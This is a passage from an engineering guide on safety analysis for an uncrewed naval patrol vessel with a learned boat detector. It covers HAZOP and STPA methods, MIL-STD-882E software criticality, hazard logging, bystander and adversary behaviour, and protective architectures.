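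### Guide words for data and networks

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, developed in the chemical industry in the 1970s. A team of specialists divides a plant into parts called nodes and combines guide words with each node's attributes. For a pipe, the guide word "no" and the attribute "flow" give the deviation "no flow". The team then looks for each deviation's causes, the hazards it could create and ways to mitigate them.

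*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022), written with support from Dstl, adapts HAZOP to machine learning. Analysts start with a diagram of the system's workflow, an account of how developers build the model, and the model's internal structure. They apply guide words at each of these levels and produce linked tables of hazards, causes, security threats and mitigations. The paper applies the method to an autonomous underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. The table gives one row from each level of that analysis.

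| Level | Node and deviation | Possible result | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Camera link: no action | Erratic path | No data from the sensor for a time | Acoustic guidance as a second sensor |
| ML lifecycle | Labelling: wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A person makes a mistake | Check labels against the true objects |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction: wrong extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable pooling settings | Choose another type of pooling |

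Low accuracy cannot hurt anyone until the vehicle acts on an inaccurate output, so Qi and colleagues call the results at the two lower levels latent hazards. They also adapt the guide words and add new ones. "Less" now means too little data, where a chemical engineer might mean too little water. The additions include "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label. In the harbour, "incapable" would apply to pictures in which a person cannot tell a distant skiff from a wave.

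Pooling, in the last row, shrinks an image inside the network by summarising neighbouring values. This could matter a lot for the example vessel. Suppose its camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. At 500 metres, a skiff four metres long with half a metre showing above the water is about 15 pixels long and 2 high. After four layers that each halve the resolution, it covers about one cell in length and an eighth of a cell in height. A team that noticed this early could choose a different network or a longer lens, whereas more pictures of skiffs might not help much.

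The links between levels are the weakest part of the method. Qi and colleagues connect deviations largely through shared guide words, so analysts who find "no localisation" at one level look for a connection with "no action" at another. They acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and that their approach works only in the ideal case where experts choose the same ones. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others, but its figures are illustrative and experts would have to supply the real ones. The case study shows that a team can carry out the analysis, but it does not compare the results with those of an ordinary HAZOP. It therefore provides little evidence of how many extra hazards the lower levels reveal.

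### The US Army's approach to control

HAZOP is also based on the assumption that problems arise only from deviations from the intended design, but the vessel could cause an accident while every part works as intended. For example, the detector might report a skiff and the planner correctly turn away from it, but the turn takes the vessel across the bow of a yacht whose skipper expected it to go straight on.

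System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to find such cases. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes how the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command uses it. The analysts first ask who has a stake in the system and what they could lose. They derive the hazards from those losses, then draw the control structure, including the commands that pass down it and the feedback that returns. Next they look for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular context, and finally for scenarios that could lead to those actions. The analysis produces requirements and test cases.

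A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the planner's order to turn away from a skiff, they are:

- The planner never gives the order, and the vessel runs into the skiff.
- It gives the order when a turn would put the vessel in front of a yacht.
- It gives the right order too early, too late or out of sequence.
- It ends the turn too soon, before the vessel is past the skiff, or holds it for too long and enters the ferry channel.

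Mutuel wants the Army to combine its separate assessments of the risk in the equipment and the risk in how soldiers use it. For a learned component, the assessment would begin with hazards in the safety data and continue through the coverage of training, the separation of training from testing, validation, and monitoring in service. It would also limit pruning, in which developers remove parts of a network to make it smaller. A pruned boat detector might keep its good average score while losing much of its ability to find rare boats.

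When the Army tried the approach on its future helicopters and the drones they would launch, the analysts found missing interfaces and produced test cases that several disciplines could use. This result from a real programme is useful evidence, but it does not show that the analysts found most of the hazards. Mutuel calls this kind of analysis an avenue rather than a complete solution.

### Software criticality and level of rigour

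To decide how much work the software behind a hazard deserves, developers can use the US standard MIL-STD-882E, which grades software by its control over the hazard and the severity of the possible accident. The standard takes this approach because engineers cannot estimate software reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability, according to a passage quoted by LDRA, a software-testing company.

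The standard has five software control categories. Roughly, autonomous software (category 1) controls hazardous hardware with no independent means of intervening. With semi-autonomous software (category 2), an independent mechanism or a person has time to intervene. Redundant fault-tolerant software (category 3) is backed by several independent defences. Influential software (category 4) supplies information that people use to make decisions, and category 5 software has no effect on safety.

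The category and the severity together give a software criticality index, on which 1 demands the most work. NDIA, a US defence industry association, hosts a presentation that reproduces the full matrix:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
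| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A collision that kills someone is catastrophic. The radar often misses wooden skiffs, so for them the example detector is close to autonomous and its index is 1. For ferries, the radar monitor provides a backup, which suggests category 2, but the index is still 1. Under this matrix, a single monitor does not reduce the work required on software whose failure could kill someone. To lower the index, the project would need enough independent defences to reach category 3, and the index would then fall only to 2.

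The index sets the level of rigour, the depth and breadth of analysis and checking that the software needs. Index 1 adds analysis of the code itself, including modified condition/decision coverage, a test measure that requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if the radar monitor overrides the planner when a craft will pass "within 100 metres" and "within the next minute", three tests are enough. In one, both conditions are true and the monitor acts. In each of the other two, a different condition is false and the monitor does not act.

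The detector's code contains few such decisions, because its behaviour depends on its weights. Testers might achieve full coverage of that code with a handful of pictures and learn almost nothing about which boats the detector misses. Nagy and Sivapragasam think that completing all the required tasks for a learned function at index 1 would probably be impossible. Testers also cannot try every input, because even for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

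A project can still go ahead without completing the tasks. Under the procedure in another NDIA presentation, the team must then give the hazard a risk level from a table in the standard, whereas a team that completes the tasks can use the results to reassess the risk. The risk level determines who may accept the risk, so a gap in testing can send the decision to a more senior official. This seems sensible, provided the official learns that the gap exists because the tests do not suit the technology.

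The other option is to lower the control category. Nagy and Miller suggest involving a person in a learned function so that it no longer counts as critical and needs no code check. They analyse each task to see whether a human can observe what the machine is doing, predict its next move and redirect it. This can reduce risk, but only if the person can catch the error. An operator ashore who watches the example vessel's camera feed sees the same glare that hides the skiff from the detector, so moving the detector to a lower category because of that operator would reduce the paperwork much more than the risk.

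Work on better tasks for learned software has been slow. Green reports that the cover letter to a 2021 draft of the standard's next revision, MIL-STD-882F, called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking", and that the draft's criticality matrix for AI was unfinished. In 2024, a working group led by the Air Force and Navy was still listing gaps and priorities for the update, according to NDIA. Green also describes 14 level-of-rigour tasks that Nagy devised for AI, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. For each task, developers answer questions such as where the data came from, so completing the tasks depends more on judgement than achieving code coverage does.

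### The US Navy's two analyses

Nagy and Sivapragasam add their questions to two existing forms of analysis. One of these, functional hazard analysis, derives the criticality index from a list of the system's functions, the severity of each failure and the control category of each function. They found no gap in this part of the process, because a collision is equally severe whether or not a model caused it. They add three columns to the form, where the team records the AI score, the reason for using learning, and the reason for the function's level of autonomy. If no person or conventional system can check the function, the team must also document its expected success rate, its sources of data and any independent review.

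Subsystem hazard analysis then examines how each function with an AI score could contribute to a hazard. It produces a table of hazards and level-of-rigour questions. Some of the questions concern the interfaces that supply the model with data. If the link from the example vessel's mast drops half of each image, should the detector train on half-images? If so, can the developers find or make enough of them, and will those resemble what a failing link produces? Others are whether the training data come from one source or several, and whether they match what the model will receive in service.

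The trial system was fictional but based on real naval research. Two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The recipient won't wait, so a late robot may hand its package to somebody else. The function that synchronises the robots is therefore safety-significant, even though timing doesn't seem dangerous in itself. The example shows why analysts need to trace how each function could lead to an accident. It is weaker evidence that the added questions prevent accidents, since the same team invented the system and the method, and was still building the system when it published.

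### Arguing that the analysis is adequate

Whichever method a team uses, a reviewer will want reason to believe that the analysis was thorough. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for that argument. The team claims that its criteria for judging risk are adequate, its process is appropriate, and its people are suitably qualified and experienced. It also claims that the resulting analysis identifies all relevant scenarios, credible causes and potential controls. The evidence might include an approved risk matrix, staff records, minutes of reviews, simulation results and, later, incident reports. The finished analysis supports the claim that the safety requirements are complete and valid.

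The claims would fit almost any technology, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, but meeting them is harder for an autonomous system. Defence risk criteria often distinguish people involved in an activity from bystanders. The fisherman is clearly a bystander, but the skipper of a navy launch who has agreed to work near the vessel is harder to classify. The public may also tolerate less risk from a machine than from a crew. With nobody aboard to spot a skiff, the team has fewer controls to choose from. If the team uses a simulator to look for hazards, it must also justify the simulator, or it may find only the hazards that the programmers thought of.

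The template also includes defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support insufficient. For example, causes may be difficult to identify, or a control may introduce a new failure. Adelard gathered many of the defeaters in workshops with outside experts. Each defeater has possible responses, such as simulation, a wider range of experts or a limited first deployment. If no control is feasible, the response may be to redesign the system.

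The word "all" in the three output claims is hard to justify. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that completeness is difficult to demonstrate, and ask the team to show that it has used all reasonable means to achieve it. A safety case would be more honest if it made this weaker claim openly.

### One row of the hazard log

The row below follows one hazard through the steps. Every figure is illustrative.

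| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function and context | Report small boats within 500 metres to the planner; daylight, harbour approaches |
| Accident | The vessel runs down a low wooden skiff and a fisherman drowns |
| Hazard | The vessel closes on a skiff that neither the detector nor the radar has reported |
| Deviations | No report; report too late |
| Causes | Too few pictures of low boats against the sun; labellers overlooked distant skiffs; pooling removes small boats; glare dazzles the camera |
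| First rating | Catastrophic and frequent |
| Data requirements | Collect 1,000 pictures of low wooden boats with the sun within 30 degrees of the camera's line of sight, half of them lying still; record sun angle, wave height and hull material; have a second person check the labels |
| Monitor requirement | Limit speed to 3 metres a second when the sun is less than 20 degrees above the horizon and within 30 degrees of the vessel's course |
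| New hazard | The slow vessel obstructs a ferry in the channel |
| Derived safety requirement | The planner must keep the patrol out of the ferry channel while the speed limit applies |

The first rating assumes the worst case, in which the detector misses every low skiff in bright sun. If the vessel would head towards such a skiff 40 times a year and the radar would miss half of them, then 20 times a year only the fisherman could prevent a collision. No navy would accept that, so the hazard needs controls.

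The data requirement specifically covers wooden boats because the radar detects them poorly, although they may be no harder to see on camera than steel boats. A team that planned its data around only the detector's weaknesses could easily overlook the need for data on wooden boats.

The monitor requirement adds a simple calculation from the clock, the vessel's position and its compass heading. It gives the monitor something useful to do where its radar cannot help. The benefit depends on the deviation. With a reaction time τ and steady braking at a rate b, a vessel moving at speed v travels

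d = vτ + v² / 2b

before it stops. Let τ be 2 seconds and b be 0.27 metres per second squared, and suppose glare delays the detector's report of a drifting skiff until it is 150 metres away. At 8 metres a second the vessel needs about 135 metres to stop, so it ends up 15 metres from the skiff and breaks the 100-metre rule. At 3 metres a second it needs about 23 metres and stops 127 metres away.

If no report comes at all, the lower speed only increases the time the vessel takes to cover the last 150 metres from 19 seconds to 50, which may not save a fisherman with a dead engine. The speed limit therefore deals with late reports, but the row stays open for missed ones until the developers have evidence about the detector or the team finds another control.

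The last two entries show why the team has to repeat the analysis after each mitigation. The speed limit was meant to address one hazard but created another involving the ferry. Keeping out of the channel may send the vessel closer to the skiffs' moorings, so the team has to check that too.

### What the first analysis misses

Before training, the team can list causes of failure known from other models, but it cannot yet examine the network itself. It might guess that the detector could rely on wakes, but it could not know that the network would learn to associate skiffs with the orange buoys at one mooring. The team therefore needs to repeat the analysis once it has a trained model to test, and it should record the failures that testers find, and their causes, in the hazard log.

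Other hazards appear only when the parts work together. The IET points out that interactions within a complex system can produce accident sequences that formal analysis did not identify. The detector, planner and monitor may each pass their own analysis, yet the vessel might swing back and forth as the planner steers it towards its route and the monitor steers it away. Simulation can reveal some of these hazards early, if the simulated harbour is realistic enough.

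Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the analysis before the system enters a new environment and at fixed points during its service. The IET also calls for an impact analysis after modifications, and suggests a short reassessment of current conditions, like the talk a work crew has before starting a job. For the example vessel, retraining the detector, replacing the camera or moving to another harbour would each require a review of the row on wooden skiffs. Changes outside the project might also require one, since some local skippers may start to cross much closer in front of the vessel once they know it always gives way.

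## Predictable behaviour of people, other systems and adversaries

A skipper who learns that the vessel always gives way may start to cut across its bow, and the navy could predict this. JSP 936 recommends including such behaviour in the risk analysis, so a team has to decide what counts as "reasonably predictable" and how to look for it.

The road-vehicle standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) uses a similar term, "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition works for skippers, because somebody can watch the harbour for a month and count how many cut across. It works much less well for attackers, because a new method of attack has no rate of occurrence until somebody uses it.

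### A procedure for interacting entities

The analysis can follow four steps:

1. **List the entities.** For the example vessel, these include the operator ashore, the technician who cleans the camera, fishermen, ferry masters, jet-ski riders, navy launches, other uncrewed vessels, smugglers and attackers.
2. **Describe how each one behaves.** State the rules it should follow, its usual deviations from them, its incentives, and how it is likely to react to the system.
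3. **Turn the descriptions into scenarios.** Each scenario needs a starting position, limits on what the entity does, and the hazard that could follow.
4. **Record what the analysis excludes, and why.**

For example, a ferry's master should keep to the channel and follow the collision regulations, but he often slows down late because he has a timetable to meet. He may also come to rely on the vessel's caution. One scenario is therefore a ferry that holds its speed while the vessel is stopped in the channel for a skiff. The team might exclude a ferry that leaves the channel at full speed, because the water outside is too shallow for it. Recording that reason is much more useful than just writing "unlikely", because a later reviewer can check it and will know to reopen the entry if the harbour authority dredges.

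The hardest part to describe is how people will react to a boat with nobody aboard. A traffic survey done before the vessel arrives can show only the usual deviations. The first estimates of these reactions will be guesses, and the navy should compare them with what happens on early patrols.

The directive partly covers this in a compulsory clause on human-centred design, which requires projects to identify a system's users, understand their characteristics and involve them in development and testing. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of users includes people who come into contact with a system or are affected by it, so the fishermen should take part in the trials.

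### Operators

The operator ashore can catch the detector's mistakes but can also add new ones. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, as when an operator starts a patrol at dusk with a detector approved only for daylight. Indirect misuse makes a hazard harder to control or an accident worse, as when the operator is reading his phone while the vessel closes on a skiff. Starting the patrol at dusk would still count as misuse if the software had a lock designed to prevent it, so adding a lock does not remove it from the analysis.

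Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a design-stage method for finding failures in the interaction between people and machines. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes and mark every point where information or a command passes between them. They apply a general list of failure modes to each point, adapt the list to the system, and trace each failure to its causes and effects.

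The list combines two viewpoints. One classifies what the person does as use, misuse, abuse or disuse by comparing it with what the designer intended. The other assesses the accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness of the machine's output. In a hypothetical air traffic example, an AI system recommends a new landing sequence that the controller cannot understand in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may ignore the system (disuse) or accept its advice without understanding it (misuse). Larwood and colleagues trace the problem to unusual input data and to a sequence that keeps changing in response to small differences in the input.

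The same could happen on the operator's screen in the harbour. Suppose the detector's confidence in a distant skiff keeps crossing the alert threshold, so the alert appears and disappears ten times a minute. One operator might mute it, while another might assume the water is clear whenever it disappears. Holding each alert on the screen for several seconds would help with both problems. The method is a sensible way to prompt this kind of thinking, but its only demonstration is the invented example, and Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for the tracing.

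*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on over-reliance. In the experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most trials, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and the adviser was described as extensively tested or still under test. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time on average, against 11.6 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier trials with advice from an algorithm, the public switched to a wrong answer 9 per cent of the time.

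Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. However, the cadets were also much better at the task, so they had less reason to take advice. They classified 77 per cent of the practice pictures correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing.

The label's effect matters more for a safety case. Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told that it was still under test. The label had no bearing on whether the advice in the experiment was right, although Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as well-calibrated trust. Similarly, an operator who knows that the detector has passed its safety review may trust it more in low sun, even if the review found it weak there.

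Operators may also take over from a system too late. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter, 2019), which Dstl funded, warns that operators who are out of the loop lose track of the situation and may be unable to regain control effectively. Fatigue, reduced vigilance and other tasks make this worse. The paper suggests using STPA with the operator as one of the controllers, and says the safety argument should address differences between how the operator thinks the system works and how it actually works.

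A team can calculate how much time the operator of the example vessel has to take over. At 8 metres a second, the vessel needs about 119 metres to brake. An operator who can first see a drifting skiff at 500 metres has 35 seconds to notice it and send the stop command if the vessel is to stay 100 metres away. If glare hides the skiff until 150 metres, he must notice it and send the command within 4 seconds just to avoid hitting it.

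Even 35 seconds may be too short for an operator to take over late in a dull watch. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of disguised boats, cites a simulated CCTV watch in which two-thirds of operators missed an important event within their field of attention. Experienced staff did no better than novices. If the safety case relies on takeover, the project should measure takeover times at both the start and the end of a watch. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires an analysis of how functions are divided between people and AI in every mode, and considers training essential for edge cases that force the team back to other ways of working.

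### Other traffic

Drivers rely on experience of what other people tend to do, and do not usually leave room for the hardest stop that the car in front could physically make. IEEE 2846 requires developers of automated cars to consider explicit assumptions about how other road users will behave. For each common driving scenario and type of road user, its method identifies the relevant properties of motion, such as speed, acceleration, heading and response time, and sets a bound on each. The scenarios include road users who ignore the right of way and those hidden behind a bus or a building.

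The same approach gives the example vessel a minimum detection distance. Suppose that a skiff heads straight for the vessel at speed w, and that the vessel must come to rest before the skiff is within 100 metres. With the earlier reaction time τ and braking rate b, a vessel moving at speed v takes

T = τ + v / b

to stop, and covers a distance d while doing so. The detector must therefore report the skiff when it is at least

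D = d + wT + 100

metres away. At 8 metres a second, the vessel takes about 32 seconds and 135 metres to stop. If skiffs never exceed 8 metres a second, D is 488 metres, just inside the detector's required range of 500. If they can reach 10 metres a second, D is 551 metres and the requirement is inadequate. The 500-metre figure thus contains an assumption about how fast fishermen drive, which the safety case should state.

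Choosing the bound takes judgement. Among the studies that the working group reviewed, one put the average speed of pedestrians at a crosswalk at 1.5 metres a second, while the highest speed for a running jaywalker was 12.4, about as fast as an Olympic sprinter. A car that allowed for that speed from every pedestrian at the kerb would hardly move. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data According to Assumptions (2023)* derives bounds from recorded traffic, using behaviour with a credible and measurable rate of occurrence. IEEE (2024) has since published IEEE 3321, a recommended practice for choosing the values, updating them as a scenario develops and validating them.

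A harbour has less suitable data. Ships broadcast their name, type and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), but small craft do not have to carry it. Speed limits based on AIS records would reflect ferries and larger yachts but not most skiffs, and radar records would miss many wooden skiffs. The navy may have to put people and cameras on the harbour wall for several weeks.

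Good bounds on behaviour are not enough to show that a system is safe. IEEE 2846 does not cover errors of perception or prediction, and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe, according to GlobalSpec's *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022). Knowing a skiff's maximum speed does not help if the detector misses the skiff. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that the standard does not specify how the ODD should affect the assumptions. This matters because a bound measured on ordinary weekdays might well fail on the day of a regatta.

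### Friendly systems that are safe only on their own

In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix its software, a boat from a rival manufacturer hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported the following month. A few weeks earlier, another uncrewed boat had accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the sea. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command" that started the engine. The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

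A single anonymous source told Reuters that faulty software and human error contributed to the two incidents, and that the boats' onboard systems had failed to communicate properly with external autonomy software. Neither report attributes the incidents to a learned component, but they do suggest adding two entities to the list, a friendly vessel that has stopped unexpectedly and a towing crew who assume that the towed boat's engine will stay off.

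The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York warns in its guidance, *Controlling interactions with other systems*, that interactions between systems can produce unsafe behaviour even if each system is safe on its own. Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, in practical guidance under the same title, examine the problem at three levels: the whole group and its possible losses, the links between its members, and each individual system. They then apply HAZOP guide words. Their case study is a quarry where driverless haulers take orders from a control system over a wireless network, and a worker can take over a hauler with a handheld remote. The guide word "late" prompts the team to ask what happens when information about a machine's position is delayed. For the example vessel, "incorrect" could prompt the team to ask what happens if a start command arrives during a tow.

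Systems that each pass a test against the same reference may still be unsafe together. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with points on a plane. A group of points is safe if no two are more than δ apart. If a regulator publishes one reference point, every point within δ of it passes the test. But two passing points on opposite sides of the reference can be up to 2δ apart, and so unsafe together. Only the reference itself is certain to be safe with every point that passes.

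Two uncrewed boats could each pass a collision-avoidance test and still collide with each other. Suppose two manufacturers each test a boat against a crewed launch that holds its course. One boat avoids the launch by turning to port and the other by turning to starboard, and both pass. If these boats meet head-on, they will turn towards the same side of the channel. The collision regulations require both to turn to starboard, but the tests with the launch did not reveal that one of them would turn to port.

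In the example of the points, adding references makes the test harder to pass, but more points are then safe with every other point that passes. A navy could likewise test against several craft that behave differently. Li and colleagues demonstrate their theory on a line of braking vehicles and on robots in a simple warehouse grid, both of which are simpler than a harbour. They also point out that IEEE 2846 does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another.

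### Adversaries

An adversary can study the system and exploit its weaknesses. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts a test by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which Marines spent six days walking around in front of a sensor to train a person detector. Eight Marines then tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Paul Scharre, whose book describes the test, warned in 2023 that it did not indicate what AI could do by then. Better detectors may well recognise people moving under a box, but an adversary could still try something else.

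Even an unarmed vessel can hurt people if an adversary influences its behaviour. Decoys could make it swerve towards a ferry. A smuggler who hides from its camera might be run down because the vessel fails to detect him, and his death would still count as unintended harm in the safety case. Disguise also endangers innocent people. Boats used in Red Sea attacks have carried dummies to look like crewed fishing boats, which gives defenders a reason to suspect real fishermen.

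Some attacks use misleading inputs, such as a printed patch on a hull. Reifschneider tested 420 patch configurations on digital images. In the most successful condition, patches hid the boat from the detector in 29 per cent of attempts, but none made the detector label a hostile vessel as a harmless one. Patches worked less often when the attacker knew less about the model. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation (2025)* reports lower success on ships than on objects in ordinary photographs. Neither study put patches on real boats, so the results are a weak guide to what would happen at sea.

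An adversary can interfere with a system before it is in use by poisoning its training data. Someone who adds wrongly labelled pictures to a data set could teach a boat detector to overlook boats with a particular marking, and test pictures from the same source might not reveal the problem. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that poisoning can lead to unsafe behaviour in operation, and requires projects to assure and record where data came from, starting from collection.

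Reifschneider's main experiment tests a proposed defence against attacking boats that look harmless to a shore camera. The defence compares the type of boat the camera reports with the boat's speed and its closing rate, which is how quickly it approaches the protected site. Reifschneider took AIS tracks of real, innocent boats and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. When the supposed recreational boats headed straight in at 15 to 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, the closing-rate check flagged 94 to 95 per cent of them, while a check on speed alone flagged about 12 per cent.

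The attacker can respond by steering off to one side. A boat moving at speed v, at an angle θ from the direct line, closes at

v cos θ

so a boat that does 20 knots at 60 degrees closes at only about 10 knots. That is just below the limit of 10.9 knots for recreational boats, and the two checks together flagged only 27 per cent of such approaches. For approaches that began 12 nautical miles out, they flagged one in 30. The attacker pays for this with time, since those approaches took about 70 minutes. Turning straight in for the last nautical mile makes the boat conspicuous again, but from attacks that began within 4 miles the median warning was then only half a minute.

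Reifschneider makes clear that these figures compare methods under test conditions and do not predict performance in the field. They do show that a 95 per cent detection rate can depend on the attacker not knowing how the check works.

### Probabilities and conditional claims

For bystanders, a team can calculate the average danger per encounter by weighting each type of encounter by how common it is, as with the detector's overall miss rate. An adversary chooses the encounter, so the relevant figure is the danger in the worst encounter that the adversary can arrange, however rare it normally is. If the vessel always fails in one of 1,000 equally common types of encounter and always handles the rest safely, the average danger is 0.1 per cent. It rises to 100 per cent when an adversary has found the weakness and arranges that type of encounter.

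A safety case can make conditional claims of the form "if attacked in this way, the system remains safe". Reifschneider similarly tests the motion checks on the assumption that the camera has already accepted the disguise, and gives no probability of an attack. Engineers can test a conditional claim without threat intelligence, and it remains valid if the threat increases.

The phrase "in this way" is the obvious weakness, because an adversary whose first method fails can try one that is not on the list. The claim will cover more if it describes the effect of the attack instead of the technique. In Reifschneider's test, it does not matter whether paint, a converted hull or a patch deceived the camera. Likewise, replacing "if a craft copies the name of a navy launch" with "whatever identity a craft sends" extends the claim to every false name.

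Conditional claims also cannot show how much protection is worth buying. ALARP compares the cost of a measure with the risk it removes, and that risk depends partly on how likely the attack is. If the vessel fails a conditional test and the fix is expensive, the risk owner still needs intelligence staff to judge how likely the attack is. That judgement is better recorded separately, so that engineers do not have to repeat their tests when the threat assessment changes.

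The automotive standards are of little use for analysing adversaries, since ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and use intended to cause harm. The distinction is useful for sorting scenarios, but a military team has to analyse the excluded scenarios as well. The team can still use probabilities to describe how most bystanders behave, provided somebody keeps checking them. Some people fall between bystanders and adversaries because they mean no harm but experiment with the vessel to see what it does.

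### Three encounters in the harbour

The table applies the procedure to three craft. All figures in the table and the discussion after it are illustrative, except those from Reifschneider.

| | Fishing boat | Jet-ski | Craft with a false identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Give way when crossing from the vessel's port side | Obey the collision regulations and the speed limit | Send a true identity and keep clear |
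| Usual deviation | The skipper is sorting his catch and keeps no lookout | Circles other boats and jumps their wakes | Uses the name of a navy launch |
| Incentive | The shortest way home | Fun, and perhaps a video | Getting close without a challenge |
| Reaction to the vessel | Comes to rely on it to stop | Repeats whatever makes it move | Tries another method if this one fails |
| Scenario | Holds its course at up to 8 metres a second | Approaches from any side at up to 20 metres a second | Approaches to within 100 metres |
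| Excluded, and why | Faster skiffs: the shore survey found none | Deliberate ramming: covered under adversaries | Radar jamming: covered by the security analysis |

The team can measure how often fishing boats fail to give way. Suppose that the shore survey recorded 1,000 skippers who should have given way, and 30 did not. At 2,000 such crossings a year, the team would expect 60 failures. If skippers learn to rely on the vessel to avoid them and the failure rate triples, there would be 180, so the navy should keep counting after the vessel enters service.

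The vessel's duty under the collision regulations makes this encounter harder. A craft with the right of way should at first hold its course and speed, then may act once the other is clearly failing to give way. At 8 metres a second, the vessel must start to respond when the skiff is 488 metres away, which is 12 metres inside the detector's required range. With the two closing at up to 16 metres a second, it has less than a second to see whether the skipper gives way. At 5 metres a second, D falls to 320 metres and the vessel can wait for almost 14 seconds. A lower patrol speed near the moorings would let the vessel follow the rules, and might also keep skippers from learning that it always stops for them.

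The jet-ski rider means no harm but is trying to provoke a reaction, so the past frequency of such approaches is a poor guide to future behaviour. The team can instead claim that if a craft approaches from any direction at up to 20 metres a second, the vessel will be stationary before the craft comes within 100 metres. At the normal patrol speed, the vessel would have to detect the craft at 867 metres, well beyond the detector's required range. If the vessel travels at 3 metres a second, detection at 385 metres is enough, so the navy could limit it to that speed on summer afternoons.

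Stopping creates another scenario, in which the rider keeps circling and the stopped vessel drifts. With a current of half a metre a second and the ferry channel 300 metres away, the operator has 10 minutes to act before the vessel reaches the channel. Many jet-skis are also about three metres long, which is the lower limit of the detector's ODD, so the team needs test images of them and a planned response to any that are shorter.

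**The craft with a false identity** matters only if the vessel acts on that identity. Suppose the team wants to let navy launches come within 30 metres for maintenance and to have the vessel recognise them by AIS. People enter AIS names and types by hand, and Reifschneider notes that researchers have documented falsification. A derived safety requirement can state that an AIS message may make the vessel more cautious but may never reduce the distance it keeps from another craft. This is easier than estimating how often somebody will impersonate a launch. The operator would have to confirm a real launch by other means. Since the planner is conventional software, a reviewer can check in its code that an AIS name has no effect on the minimum distance.

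A false message could still make the vessel stop for a boat that does not exist. This would spoil the patrol and could be dangerous in the ferry channel, so the earlier requirement about staying out of the channel may need to apply more widely.

The project might also want to use Reifschneider's motion checks to find impostors. Together, these checks wrongly flagged 12.3 per cent of innocent recreational boats. If 100 such boats passed each day and the same rate applied, about 12 would be flagged. If the vessel went closer to inspect each one, it would make about 12 more close approaches to harmless people each day to find a very rare attacker. The flags should go to the operator, and the vessel should keep its distance.

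## Architectures that limit what the learned component can do

The motion flags go only to an operator, so a false flag cannot steer the vessel. Designers can follow the Military Aviation Authority's advice to reduce criticality and limit the boat detector similarly, by restricting what its output can change or by adding equipment that corrects its mistakes. Engineers can then focus their most demanding checks on a small amount of conventional software, which they know how to trace and test.

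### Six kinds of protection

The table shows how six common measures might work on the example vessel.

| Measure | What it receives | What triggers it | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory use | Detections on a screen | A detection above the alert threshold | Prompts the operator, who decides whether to turn | The operator follows a false alert, or assumes that no alert means clear water |
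| Hard limit on outputs | The planner's speed and rudder commands | A command beyond the limit | Cuts the command back to the limit | A command within the limit is still wrong |
| Safety monitor | Radar contacts | A craft will pass within 100 metres in the next minute | Overrides the planner | The radar gets no echo, or gets one too late |
| Verified backup | The monitor's order and the vessel's speed | The monitor's override | Stops the vessel | Stopping is itself dangerous, as in the ferry channel |
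| Diverse sensors | Camera and radar data, perhaps thermal images too | A report from any one sensor | Makes the planner treat the boat as real | Every sensor misses the same boat |
| Manual override | Video over a radio link | The operator's judgement | Sends a stop command | Glare, inattention or a lost link |

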